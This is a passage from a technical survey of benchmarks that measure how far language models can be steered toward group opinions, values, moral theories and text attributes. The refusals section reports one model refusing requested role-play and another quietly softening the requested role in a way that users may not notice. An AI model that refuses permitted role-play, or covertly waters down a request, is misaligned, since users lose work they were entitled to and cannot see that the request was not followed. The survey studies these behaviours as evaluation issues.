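| Model, "pretend" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The distance between two rows is the sum of the gaps between their running totals, counted from left to right. The group's totals after the first three options are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, and the default model's are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The gaps are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, so the distance is 1.00 and the default model's alignment is 1 − 1.00/3 = 0.67. The steerability score for this question is 0.92, the highest alignment among the three prompts, so steering raised alignment by 0.25.

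In the last row, the model always picks the group's most common answer, yet it scores no better than the default, which leans the other way. The metric therefore penalises a model for overstating a group's agreement as well as for misjudging which answer it favours. This mattered for models of the time such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers converged on the most common views of liberals and moderates, including near-unanimous approval of Joe Biden.

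A model can also get a fairly high score with no information about the group. In the example, choosing among the four options at random would give a distance of 0.50 and an alignment of 0.83. This may help explain why ada, an early OpenAI model without post-training, had the highest default alignment of the nine models with every income bracket and every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Evaluators who use this metric should therefore report the score for random answers next to the model's.

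The formula is also slightly biased towards steering, because it picks the best prompt separately for each question after the results are known, while the default gets only one attempt. Prompts that only added noise could therefore appear to help. A user must choose one prompt in advance, and in the example a user who chose the biography would get 0.83 instead of 0.92.

Even with this advantage, steering helped only modestly. The researchers steered the nine models, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models moved somewhat closer to the groups they were imitating, though ada did not. The improvement was about the same for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. If steering raises alignment from 0.75 to 0.80 for one group and from 0.65 to 0.70 for another, the second is still 0.10 behind. An average over groups would not show these gaps,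 so the evaluator should also report the scores of the best and worst represented groups. All nine models are long obsolete, so the result doesn't show how well current models represent these groups.

### A typical member or a cross-section

In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined this kind of steering in general terms. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes if, for any question and any attribute in the set, it produces a response that faithfully reflects the attribute. An attribute can be a value, a school of thought or a group of people. They distinguish this from distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

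OpinionQA combines the two, because it names a group and then compares the model's whole distribution of answers with the group's. Other tests treat the group's most common answer as the only correct one, and the two standards can reward opposite behaviour. Suppose 60% of a group prefers answer A and 40% prefers B. On OpinionQA's alignment metric, a model that answers A 60% of the time scores a perfect 1, while one that always answers A scores 0.60. If A is the only correct answer, the first model is right 60% of the time and the second 100%. The better standard depends on the use. Someone piloting a survey needs the group's full range of opinion, while a writer who wants one plausible character may prefer a typical member.

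Sorensen and colleagues note that a moral framework may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, whereas members of a population often disagree. They also warn that very broad attributes can reduce a group to a stereotype, and that someone has to decide which attributes a model should accept.

Their paper also proposes trade-off steerable benchmarks, which test whether one model can be directed to balance several objectives in different ways. The evaluator chooses the objectives, such as respect for authority and care, and a set of functions that each combine the scores on those objectives into a single number. A model counts as steerable if, for every function, the version steered towards that function scores at least as high on it as the versions steered towards the others. The paper suggests the sum of each version's result on its own function as one possible benchmark score.

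Suppose a model scores as follows on two objectives:

| Steered towards | Care | Authority | Equal average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care only | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Authority only | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both equally | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Each version is the best of the three at its own task, so the model meets the definition, and its total is 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 = 2.40. But a model that was unaffected by steering and always scored 0.85 on both objectives would total 2.55, and it would also meet the definition because its three versions tie. The total is meant to reward general ability together with steerability, but in this example general ability outweighs the lack of steerability.

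Subtracting the average score of the two mismatched versions isolates the effect of steering. For care, this gives 0.90 − (0.40 + 0.70)/2 = 0.35. It gives 0.30 for authority and 0.10 for the equal balance, for a total of 0.75, while the model that ignored the steering gets 0. The calculation still assumes that the values share a common scale, which many philosophers who believe in a plurality of values reject.

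In 2024, there was no standard benchmark for measuring whether language models take on requested opinions and values. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, made two by relabelling existing data. One uses morally loaded questions from Reddit, each with at least two chatbot responses. Three crowdworkers had recorded which of six moral values each response involved and whether it agreed with them. For each value, the researchers scored each crowdworker's judgement as −1, 0 or +1, then added the three scores and rescaled the sum to between 0 and 1, giving seven possible levels. A target sets a desired level for one or more values, and the model has to select the response that fits it best. Targets that include all six values have 7⁶ = 117,649 possible combinations of levels, so the researchers sampled ten targets for each number of values a target could include.

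These labels lose some information. A response gets 0.5 on loyalty if it has nothing to do with loyalty, or if one annotator thought it supported loyalty, one thought it opposed loyalty and one was neutral. Choosing between finished responses is also easier than writing one, and mainly shows that a model can recognise a value.

### Reddit communities as the standard

Polls cover a limited set of questions and record only the chosen option. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Reddit posts and comments from 2024, collected from 30 pairs of contrasting communities in 19 domains, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree or r/apple and r/Android.

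A program found topics that both communities in a pair discussed, with at least 200 comments from each. For every topic, the researchers gave 50 comments from each community to GPT-4o, using the names "r/A" and "r/B" so that it would rely on the comments rather than on prior knowledge of the communities. GPT-4o wrote open-ended questions with a typical response from each community, and multiple-choice questions with each community's answer. The researchers call these answers silver labels, rather than gold, because they came from a model instead of people. They did this four times per topic, with new comments each time, which produced 12 open-ended questions for each of 347 topics and 5,552 multiple-choice questions in total.

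To steer a model towards a community, the researchers put the 12 open-ended questions on the topic and that community's responses in the prompt. The model then answered the multiple-choice questions. The best of the 13 models agreed with about 65% of the silver labels, compared with 81% for human experts. Larger models did better, and examples in the prompt worked noticeably better than relying on what a model had learned in training. If the two communities' labels differ on every question, a model that ignores the examples can average at most 50% across a pair, so a score of 65% suggests the steering had some effect.

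The human and model scores may not be directly comparable. Four volunteers who knew Reddit checked a sample of the material by choosing between two answers, while the example that Chen and colleagues print for models has three. The volunteers could also say that they did not know a community, and the researchers dropped those responses. The 81% also limits what a model's score can mean, since knowledgeable people reject about one label in five. A model that scored 95% would probably match GPT-4o's reading of the comments more closely than people do.

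It is debatable whether a community's posts are a fair standard for its views. The posts are recent, written in the members' own words and not prompted by an interviewer. But the people who post in r/Parenting are not a random sample of parents, and probably not of the forum's readers either. Moderators remove some comments, and the researchers excluded posts with fewer than five replies. They also selected communities for contrast and asked GPT-4o to bring out differences, so the questions overrepresent the points on which the two sides disagree most. Finally, one label per question cannot show disagreement within a community, which OpinionQA records.

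Steer-Bench can show that a model picks up a forum's outlook from examples, which is useful for a moderation tool or a community assistant, but not that the model represents the views of parents or conservatives in general. A model that accurately represents American parents might do badly on the r/Parenting questions, and the evaluator would need a survey with a representative sample to discover that the model was accurate.

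### Asking for a value at a given strength

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, measure whether a model can express a value strongly, weakly or negatively on request. They define steerability with intensity as follows. The user supplies one or more values aᵢ, each with a desired strength λᵢ. The model is steerable if the measured strength of every value in its response is close to the strength requested:

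I(response, aᵢ) ≈ λᵢ for every i

The experiments covered ten models, 500 questions and 32 values. The values came from four lists: the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic human values, moral foundations such as loyalty, the philosopher W. D. Ross's moral duties, and human rights. The prompts set each value at one of four strengths: +2 ("strongly values"), +1 ("slightly values"), −1 ("slightly rejects") or −2 ("strongly rejects"). In one kind of prompt, the model had to answer as a person who, for example, strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them. In the other, it had to infer the person's outlook from three short texts that expressed the value at the intended strength.

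The researchers scored each response on a scale from −10 to 10 and reported the gain, which is the steered score minus the default score. This measure is looser than their definition because the labels from −2 to +2 have no fixed positions on the scale. The results therefore show whether a stronger request produces a stronger response, but not whether the model produces the specified strength.

### Why the judge ranks instead of rating

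Researchers usually get such a score by asking an LLM judge for a number. Kim and colleagues tested this method by having several models rate 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values from −10 to 10, and compared it with a ranking-based method.

| | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance between judges | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Average gap between highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Texts on which the sign flipped between judges | 48% | 29% |
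| Average change after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts scores higher | 77.4% | 84.2% |

A variance of 12.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5 points on a 20-point scale, and a variance of 2.1 to about 1.4 points. For nearly half of the texts, the rating judges disagreed on whether the text supported or opposed the value. Many of these texts were probably close to neutral, where a small difference in rating can change the sign.

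The ranking method starts from a database of anchor texts with known scores. To build it, language models compared pairs of texts and chose the one that supported a value more. A statistical model, the Plackett–Luce model, then found the scores that best explained all the choices. It assigns each text a strength θ, and the probability that text A ranks above text B is:

e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B))

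If A's strength is one unit higher than B's, A should win 73% of the time. The researchers rescaled the results to a range of −10 to 10. People corrected scores that at least two of seven models had flagged as implausible.

To score a new response, a judge ranks it among five anchors spread across the scale, in three rounds with new anchors each time. The judge only ranks the responses, so it doesn't have to decide what a particular score means. The program then holds the anchors' scores fixed and finds the response's most likely score from the rankings. Suppose, for simplicity, that the anchors are always at −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. If the judge places the response between the top two every time, the best-fitting score is about 6. If it places the response above the +8 anchor in one of the three rounds, the estimate rises to about 7.4.

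In a check with 25 people, the database scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, while the ratings of four language models differed by 2.1 to 4.2. When people sorted texts into six ordered levels, the method's level matched theirs 60.8% of the time and was within one level 86.7% of the time. The method is therefore better suited to averaging over many responses than to judging a single one.

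Some of ranking's advantage over rating may come from repetition, since a ranking score combines several comparisons and a plain rating uses only one call to the judge. Averaging repeated ratings would also reduce random error, but it would not remove a judge's bias.

Studies that use plain ratings are still informative if they score the default and steered responses with the same judge and the same scoring prompt. Suppose a judge rates a default response 2 and a steered response 6, a gain of 4. A second judge who always scores three points lower would rate them −1 and 3, also a gain of 4. But if the first judge rated the default response and the second rated the steered one, the gain would shrink to 1. Changing only the wording of the scoring prompt between the two ratings can have the same effect. Gains from studies that use different judges are therefore hard to compare, and so are absolute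 claims such as "this model opposes tradition".

This also applies to the ratings used by Xu and colleagues and by Samuel and colleagues, although the sample answers in PersonaGym should make its judges more consistent, much as anchor texts do.

### Which values models will express

The ten models in the VALUEFLOW experiments, all from 2025 or shortly before, fell roughly into three groups. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and GLM-4 moved furthest in response to both positive and negative requests. GPT-4.1, Qwen3, gpt-oss and Mistral 3.1 responded clearly to positive requests and moderately to negative ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 moved least, especially when asked to reject benevolence or universalism (concern for all people and for nature). When the prompts included example texts, this order stayed the same but the extremes were milder. The researchers also used Gemma 3 as the judge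 because its choices depended least on the order of the texts, but a judge from outside the ten would have ruled out any advantage for its own writing.

Steerability varied as much between values as between models. Models could be steered towards hedonism and most of the rights, but were hard to steer away from them. Security scores moved mostly downwards because they were high by default, which left little room to steer them higher, as in the data of Miehling and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 barely moved when asked to reject benevolence. Limited room can't explain this, because a model that endorses a value by default has most of the scale below it.

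Conformity scores hardly moved in either direction, perhaps partly because of how the request was worded. In one test, models asked to reject conformity by name still scored 4.7, which counts as support, but they scored −1.7 when asked to reject two of its components, following rules and avoiding upsetting others. For benevolence, the two kinds of request gave similar scores (−3.3 by name and −3.7 by components). An evaluator should therefore describe a value in more than one way before concluding that a model cannot give it up.

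The meaning of a score also depends on the probe questions. The models shifted about as much on questions unrelated to a value as on closely related ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that models often supply reasons that fit the value even when little in the context supports them. Such answers count as successes on the test, but a user who asked for an assistant that values tradition may not want to hear about tradition in every answer.

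A printed example shows a related problem, because its question does not fully separate benevolence from universalism. The prompt defines benevolence as concern for people one is close to, and the question is whether to give savings to a charity or spend them on a luxury. When asked to reject benevolence strongly, most models chose to keep the money. Qwen3 chose to donate it, giving the reason that this went against the interests of those close to it. That answer could be consistent with the steering, although it looks like a failure to follow it, because somebody could care little about their friends and still give to strangers.

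### Several values at once

The researchers also asked for several values in one prompt. When two values were similar, their effects roughly added up. If the prompt asked for one strongly and the other slightly, the response moved further towards the first, and swapping the strengths moved it further towards the second. When the values were opposed, the models tended to favour one. When the prompt asked them to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one score often fell sharply while the other fell only a little or even rose.

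When a prompt requested five values, one at +2, two at +1, one at −1 and one at −2, the value at +2 largely determined the result. Negative requests mostly weakened a value instead of reversing it. For example, benevolence ended up near neutral when it was set to −2 and universalism to +2. A mild positive request could even lower the value. Conformity sometimes fell below its default when the prompt mildly requested it and strongly requested universalism.

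These results resemble those of Liu and colleagues, whose models had trouble playing liberals with conservative opinions. But some of the combinations would be hard for people too. Someone could care deeply about all of humanity and strongly reject the welfare of their own friends, but this is unusual, and a short answer about a charity leaves little room to portray such a person. The test has no human baseline, so we don't know how much of the failure is due to the models.

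The effect of a value prompt also fades over a long conversation. In 100-turn conversations with Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the instruction about benevolence appeared only at the start. The scores drifted towards neutral after both positive and negative instructions, slightly faster after negative ones.

### Refusals

A low score under negative steering can mean that the model did not understand the request, understood it but answered in its usual way, or refused. Refusals became more common as requests became more negative and peaked at −2. gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 4 refused most often, and Grok 4 was among the models that refused least.

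Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 were the two least steerable models, but they differed in how often they refused. On benevolence and universalism, Claude's refusal rate was more than 20% above that of other models, while Phi-4's was among the lowest. In the charity example, Claude declined to play somebody who rejects the well-being of people close to them, because this could normalise harmful attitudes. Phi-4 answered but softened the role by proposing to divide the money between the charity and the luxury, which is harder for a user to notice than a refusal.

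Refusals can also distort the score. Claude's reply expressed concern for loved ones, so a judge that ranks texts by benevolence could well place it near the top, and the evaluator would record strong benevolence even though the model gave no answer in character. It is safer to report the refusal rate separately and calculate the gain both with and without refusals. Santurkar and colleagues also excluded refusals from their alignment score, though their models rarely refused multiple-choice questions.

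### From values back to opinions

Kim and colleagues also used values to predict the opinions of groups in OpinionQA. They used 5% of the data to estimate how strongly each group's answers expressed each value. They then put this profile in the prompt and checked whether the model picked the group's most common answer to other questions. When prompts only named the group, average accuracy was 56.6% for Qwen3 and 51.2% for Phi-4. With the value profile, it rose to 59.1% and 55.7%.

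The gains were uneven. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4% on religious groups but fell from 60.3% to 57.2% on groups defined by region. The profiles also contain information from the groups' real answers, which the simpler prompt lacks. A fairer comparison would give the model those answers directly, without converting them into values. Because this test counts only the most common answer as correct, it would also reward a model for caricaturing a group, which the original OpinionQA metric penalises.

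### Reasoning under a named moral theory

When a user asks for a moral theory, the conclusion alone is weak evidence. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both advise against a lie, for different reasons. The researchers behind *MOREBENCH* (2025) therefore score the reasoning. One part of their benchmark, MoReBench-Theory, has 150 moral dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories:

- Kantian deontology judges an act by duties and by principles that everyone could follow.
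- Jeremy Bentham's act utilitarianism favours the act that produces the most happiness overall.
- Aristotelian virtue ethics asks what a person of good character would do.
- T. M. Scanlon's contractualism looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject.
- David Gauthier's contractarianism looks for rules that self-interested people would agree to.

Experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, such as considerations that a good answer under the theory should mention. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). The score is in effect the weighted share of criteria that the model handles correctly, by meeting the positive ones and avoiding the negative ones. Suppose a list has only four criteria, weighted +3, +2, +1 and −3. A response that meets the first and third and avoids the error in the last gets (3 + 1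 + 3) / 9 = 78%. If it made that error, it would get 4/9 = 44%.

An LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, decides whether a response meets each criterion. On a sample of 7,176 decisions, it matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other.

The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main results are about thinking traces, the intermediate text that a reasoning model produces before its answer, but they also scored the final answers.

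| Average score | Thinking trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Contractualism | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Virtue ethics | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Contractarianism | 56.7 | 68.8 |

The researchers conclude that models are biased towards Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. They suggest this may be because these theories are more common in academic writing or because post-training on human preferences favours them, but they tested neither explanation.

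The final answers support part of this conclusion. The gap between the highest and lowest theory is almost as large as in the traces (8.6 points against 9.2), and contractarianism is last in both. But virtue ethics, which trailed contractualism in the traces, scores about as high in the answers. Models also differ much less in their answers than in their traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 on virtue ethics in its trace but 74.6 in its answer. For most closed models, including Gemini, outsiders see only a summary of the trace, so a low trace score may reflect what the summary left out. The answer's score is the better measure of steering because users act on the answer.

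Answer length complicates comparisons between models because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the shortest final answers and had the two lowest overall scores, 64.8 and 64.2, while every other model scored at least 71.9. When the researchers divided each score by the number of characters to correct for length, the two Claude models moved to the top. This correction assumes that an answer twice as long should earn twice the score, which is probably too strict, so neither ranking is fully convincing.

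It is also unclear whether the gap between theories reflects partiality. Each theory has its own dilemmas and criteria, so the contractarian criteria may be harder to satisfy. The significance test accounts for differences between models, but not for the possibility that another 30 dilemmas would produce a different ranking of the theories. Using the same dilemmas for all five theories would reduce this problem.

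The scores also aren't compared with the model's default answers. A thorough answer that mentions duties, consequences and fairness could meet many of the criteria for several theories, regardless of which one the user named. An evaluator could measure the instruction's effect by also running each dilemma without naming a theory, and by grading each steered answer against the other theories' criteria. If an answer scored 75% on the Kantian criteria and 72% on the utilitarian ones after the model was told to reason as a Kantian, the model would be good at moral reasoning in general, but the instruction would have made little difference.

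## Measuring distance from the user's goal and unwanted changes

Most tests of personas and values score one requested quality at a time, but someone who asks a model to rewrite a letter usually wants some properties to change by a certain amount and the rest to stay the same. Chang and colleagues built a test for such requests that measures the distance between the rewritten text and the user's goal. It splits that distance into miscalibration (requested changes that are too large or too small) and side effects (unwanted changes). A program writes the requests and scores the results. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) instead had people write the prompts and other people judge how close the results came to the goal.

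### Texts as points in a goal space

A goal space has one axis from 0 to 1 for each attribute of a text. Chang and colleagues use four attributes that a program can calculate:

- Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the US school grade a reader needs. It equals 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59.
- Formality is the percentage of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, minus the percentage of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections, plus 100, divided by 2.
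- Lexical diversity is the average number of words a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive.
- Length is based on the number of words.

To put the attributes on a common scale, the researchers measured 8,303 news articles, passages from novels, Reddit posts and screen synopses. They then rescaled each attribute so that the middle 95% of its values ran from 0 to 1. This range covers grades 2.8 to 12.9 for reading difficulty and 78 to 1,509 words for length. An error of one school grade therefore counts as much as an error of about 140 words, though some users might weigh these errors differently.

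The source text, the user's goal and the model's output are three points in this space. Three scores describe how they relate, and zero is the best value for each:

- Steering error = distance from output to goal
- Miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance from source to goal
- Orthogonality = error at right angles to the requested direction / distance from source to output

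Suppose a user wants a text rewritten to be harder to read but equally formal. On the axes of reading difficulty and formality, the source is at (0.4, 0.4), the goal is at (0.7, 0.4), and the model's rewrite is at (0.6, 0.6). The user wanted to raise the reading level from grade 6.8 to grade 9.9, but the rewrite only reached grade 8.9 and was also more formal than the source.

The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.224. The rewrite fell 0.1 short of the requested 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. It moved 0.2 along each axis, a total distance of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.283, so orthogonality is 0.2/0.283 = 0.71. A yes/no check of whether the text became harder to read would record only a pass.

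Orthogonality measures how much of the movement is a side effect. It is the sine of the angle between the requested and the actual movement, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the share of the movement that was requested. At 0.71, the angle is 45 degrees, and the text moved as far in the unwanted direction as in the wanted one.

Other rewrites of the same text show what each score adds:

| Output | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality | Harder to read? |
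|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.60), too little, with a side effect | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.71 | Yes |
| (0.90, 0.40), too much | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.00 | Yes |
| (0.70, 0.60), right amount, with a side effect | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.55 | Yes |
| (0.41, 0.42), hardly changed | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.89 | Yes |
| (0.40, 0.40), copied | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 | No |

The rewrites in the second and third rows are equally far from the goal but need different corrections, and the steering error alone doesn't show this. Miscalibration has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish changing the text too much from changing it too little. An output at (0.50, 0.40) would also score 0.67. An evaluator who wants to correct a model should keep the sign of the error.

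Orthogonality can be misleading when a text hardly moves. The formula divides by the distance the text moved, so the rewrite at (0.41, 0.42) has the highest value in the table even though its formality rose by only 0.02. If the model had changed nothing, the orthogonality would be 0.

### Why the goals do not come from chat logs

Many benchmarks use requests from chat logs, where some kinds of request are far more common than others. Chang and colleagues note that users often ask for a text to be made longer and more formal, but rarely shorter and more formal. A model could do well on such a benchmark without being able to handle the second kind of request. Chang and colleagues therefore sample goals evenly across the space of possible goals and choose source texts so that unusual ones are also well represented.

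Their main test has 64 source texts with 32 goals each, or 2,048 requests. Each goal is to change three randomly chosen attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7, up or down, as far as the scale allows, and keep the fourth the same. A template turns the goal into a prompt, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5 and no modifier in between. In the comparison between models, the prompt also includes an instruction not to change anything else, even if the result sounds unnatural.

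Sampling requests evenly helps an evaluator measure how many kinds of request a model can handle. To predict how satisfied current users will be, the evaluator should weight requests by how often people make them. The researchers found that scores changed little whether they sampled source texts evenly or without rebalancing them. But they varied only the source texts, so the comparison doesn't show whether taking goals from chat logs would change the scores.

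The choice of goals probably matters more. When asked to change reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.404. When asked to raise one and lower the other, it had a median error of 0.535. If we treat these medians as averages, a test with 90% of the easier requests would give an error of about 0.42, and an evenly split test about 0.47. The other model families also did worse on requests for opposite changes.

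The template's modifiers are vague, so "more formal" could mean an increase of 0.25 or 0.45. To avoid penalising models for this ambiguity, the researchers sort the requested and actual changes into the same set of ranges before scoring them. A request for 0.25 that produces 0.45 counts as correct.

This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a model may use different ranges from the evaluator's. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026), Claude Haiku changed a resource allocation in response to ten words ranging from "slightly" to "drastically". They produced only five different median allocations, and four of the weaker words produced the same one. The starting allocation also explained much more of the variation than the word did. Some miscalibration may therefore come from the wording, which an evaluator could test by giving numbers instead, such as the desired school grade.

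### How far the models were from the goal

Chang and colleagues tested 16 models, the newest of which, such as GPT-4.1, date from April 2025. The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for choosing a random level for each attribute.

Random levels are an easy baseline to beat. Copying the original text unchanged is a more natural baseline, because its error is the length of the requested change. If a user wants three attributes to change by 0.4 each, copying gives an error of √(3 × 0.4²) = 0.69. For a request of this size, an error of 0.452 means the model covered only about a third of the distance to the goal.

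Larger models came closer to the requested degree of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Orthogonality hardly improved, with the best median being 0.718 for Llama 3.3 70B, an angle of about 46 degrees, as in the worked example.

Chang and colleagues attribute the models' poor steerability largely to side effects. But when a request covers several attributes, orthogonality also rises if the model fulfils one part of the request better than another. Suppose a user wants both formality and length to rise by 0.3, and the model raises only formality. Orthogonality is then 0.71 even though no other attribute has changed, because the text moved along one axis instead of diagonally between the two. In the main test, every request included three of the four attributes, so an unknown share of the 0.718 orthogonality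 score comes from uneven fulfilment. An evaluator can separate side effects from uneven fulfilment by also reporting the average change in the attributes that the prompt did not mention.

The better evidence of side effects is a plot of how individual texts changed when the prompt asked for a different reading difficulty but not a different level of formality. When Llama 3.3 70B made texts harder to read, it generally made them more formal too.

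Reading difficulty and formality often go together in ordinary writing, but the formulas don't require it, because difficulty depends on the length of words and sentences and formality on parts of speech. One request was to make a Reddit post about a farewell party more formal but easier to read. Llama 3.1 8B replaced plain words with long ones and kept the long sentences, so the post became much harder to read. After further training, the same model used moderately longer words but cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which made the post both more formal and easier to read.

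Steering a model through its activations also causes side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, so steering towards one behaviour could change another without the reverse being true. Their size depended mainly on the target behaviour, and their direction was largely predictable from the unsteered model's activations. For prompted models, a table with a row for each requested attribute and a column for each measured one would show this kind of asymmetry, which a single orthogonality score hides.

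### Better prompts and more attempts

The researchers tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B's results with better prompts. They asked it to plan its edits first, gave it specific advice such as combining short sentences, or left out the warning not to change anything else. Advice without the warning lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high with every prompt. The warning seems to involve a trade-off, since it reduced side effects somewhat but also made the model change too little.

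A poor score could mean that the model cannot produce the desired text, or that it can but rarely does. Best-of-N sampling helps distinguish these cases. The model answers the same prompt N times with some randomness, and the evaluator keeps the answer with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, better than any of the 16 models on a single attempt, and its median orthogonality fell to 0.673.

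Each doubling of the number of attempts, N, lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The median error was therefore still at least 0.25 after five doublings, from 4 attempts to 128. The model can give better answers, but most requests still had no answer close to the goal.

This doesn't prove that the model can't reach the remaining goals, because another prompt might have worked. Chang and colleagues kept each requested change within the range of its scale, but a goal that is possible on each axis separately may be hard to reach on all four at once, for example if a text has to become much shorter without losing its content. They didn't have people attempt the same rewrites, which would have shown how much of the error is avoidable.

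Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, calculate how many samples are needed to find out what a model can reach. They borrow two terms from control theory. An output is reachable if some input leads to it from a given start of a conversation, and a model is controllable over a range of outputs if it can reach all of them from every start. The evaluator divides the scale into N bands, draws inputs at random and records which bands the outputs land in. To find every band that the model hits with a probability of at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, the number of samples m must satisfy:

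m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

With ten bands of formality, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this gives log(0.005)/log(0.95) = 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. If none of them lands in the most informal band, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model reaches it less than 5% of the time with inputs of this kind. Detecting rarer outputs takes more samples. In experiments with language and image models, Cheng and colleagues found that controllability was fragile and depended heavily on the model, the task and the set-up. A model that reaches the whole range in one kind of conversation therefore may not do so in another.

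### Training a model to reduce the error

If good answers are possible but rare, training might make them more common. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with the steering error as a penalty. They used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request asked for a change in one of them. They then tested the model on 1,024 requests with new texts. In two further runs, they penalised only miscalibration or only orthogonality.

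| Average score | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

These are averages on two axes, so they aren't comparable with the medians on four axes from the main test. Training on the full steering error reduced that error by 60% and beat choosing the best of 128 attempts. Nearly all of the gain came from better calibration, while orthogonality rose slightly.

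The low orthogonality before training is partly an artefact of copying. In 135 of the 1,024 cases (13.2%), the model returned the source text unchanged. A copied text has no side effects, so its orthogonality counts as 0, although the user got nothing they asked for. Without the copies, the average is 0.147/0.868 = 0.169, slightly more than after training, when the copying had stopped. Copying doesn't improve the two other scores in this way. A copied text has a miscalibration of exactly 1, and the model's average before training was 0.986, hardly better than if it had copied everything.

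The run that penalised only orthogonality produced the fewest side effects in the table but the largest steering error, even larger than with no training. Evaluators should therefore never report a side-effect score alone, and should also state how many outputs are identical or nearly identical to the source.

The researchers also tested the trained model on requests to change both attributes. Before training, average orthogonality (lower is better) was 0.216 when both had to change in the same direction and 0.330 when they had to change in opposite directions. After training, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. Chang and colleagues take the closed gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes more independently. But the gap closed mainly because the score for changes in the same direction got worse, while the score for opposite changes barely improved. The model's copying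 before training may have made the earlier scores look too good here as well.

### Newer models

The models in this test are more than a year and a half old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Studies from 2026 suggest that newer models still make broad changes when they revise a text, although these studies don't place the user's goal in a goal space.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three models, including GPT-5.4, rewrite 300 personal narratives with three different prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. Programs then counted 13 markers of style. When the prompt simply asked for an improved text, all 13 markers shifted significantly and in the same direction in every model. The rewrites had more varied vocabulary, more elaborate punctuation, fewer contractions and less use of the first person. For GPT-5.4, the average shift was 0.60 standard deviations, a moderately large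 effect. Some of these changes may be what a user means by an improvement rather than side effects. But a user who wanted to keep a personal voice would probably object to the reduced use of the first person.

A narrower request makes unwanted changes easier to identify. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues gave models human-written essays with expert feedback and asked them to correct only the grammar. The models still changed the meaning significantly. The four attributes that Chang and colleagues measure might not reveal this, since a sentence's meaning can change while its length, vocabulary and grammar stay much the same.

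Small open models also have trouble controlling the strength of more than one quality at once. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) measured how well six of them controlled one quality, alone and together with another. Qwen-14B, the best model on the harder quality, scored 0.64 when the prompt asked for that quality alone and 0.39 when the prompt also set a fixed level for the other, though results varied widely between cases.

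### What a model can produce and what people can get from it

In all of these tests, the researchers wrote the prompts or generated them from a template. In practice, users have to find the right words themselves, and a model that can produce an excellent text is of little use to someone who cannot get it to do so. Vafa and colleagues divide a user's disappointment into two parts:

best possible output − output the user gets = producibility gap + steerability gap

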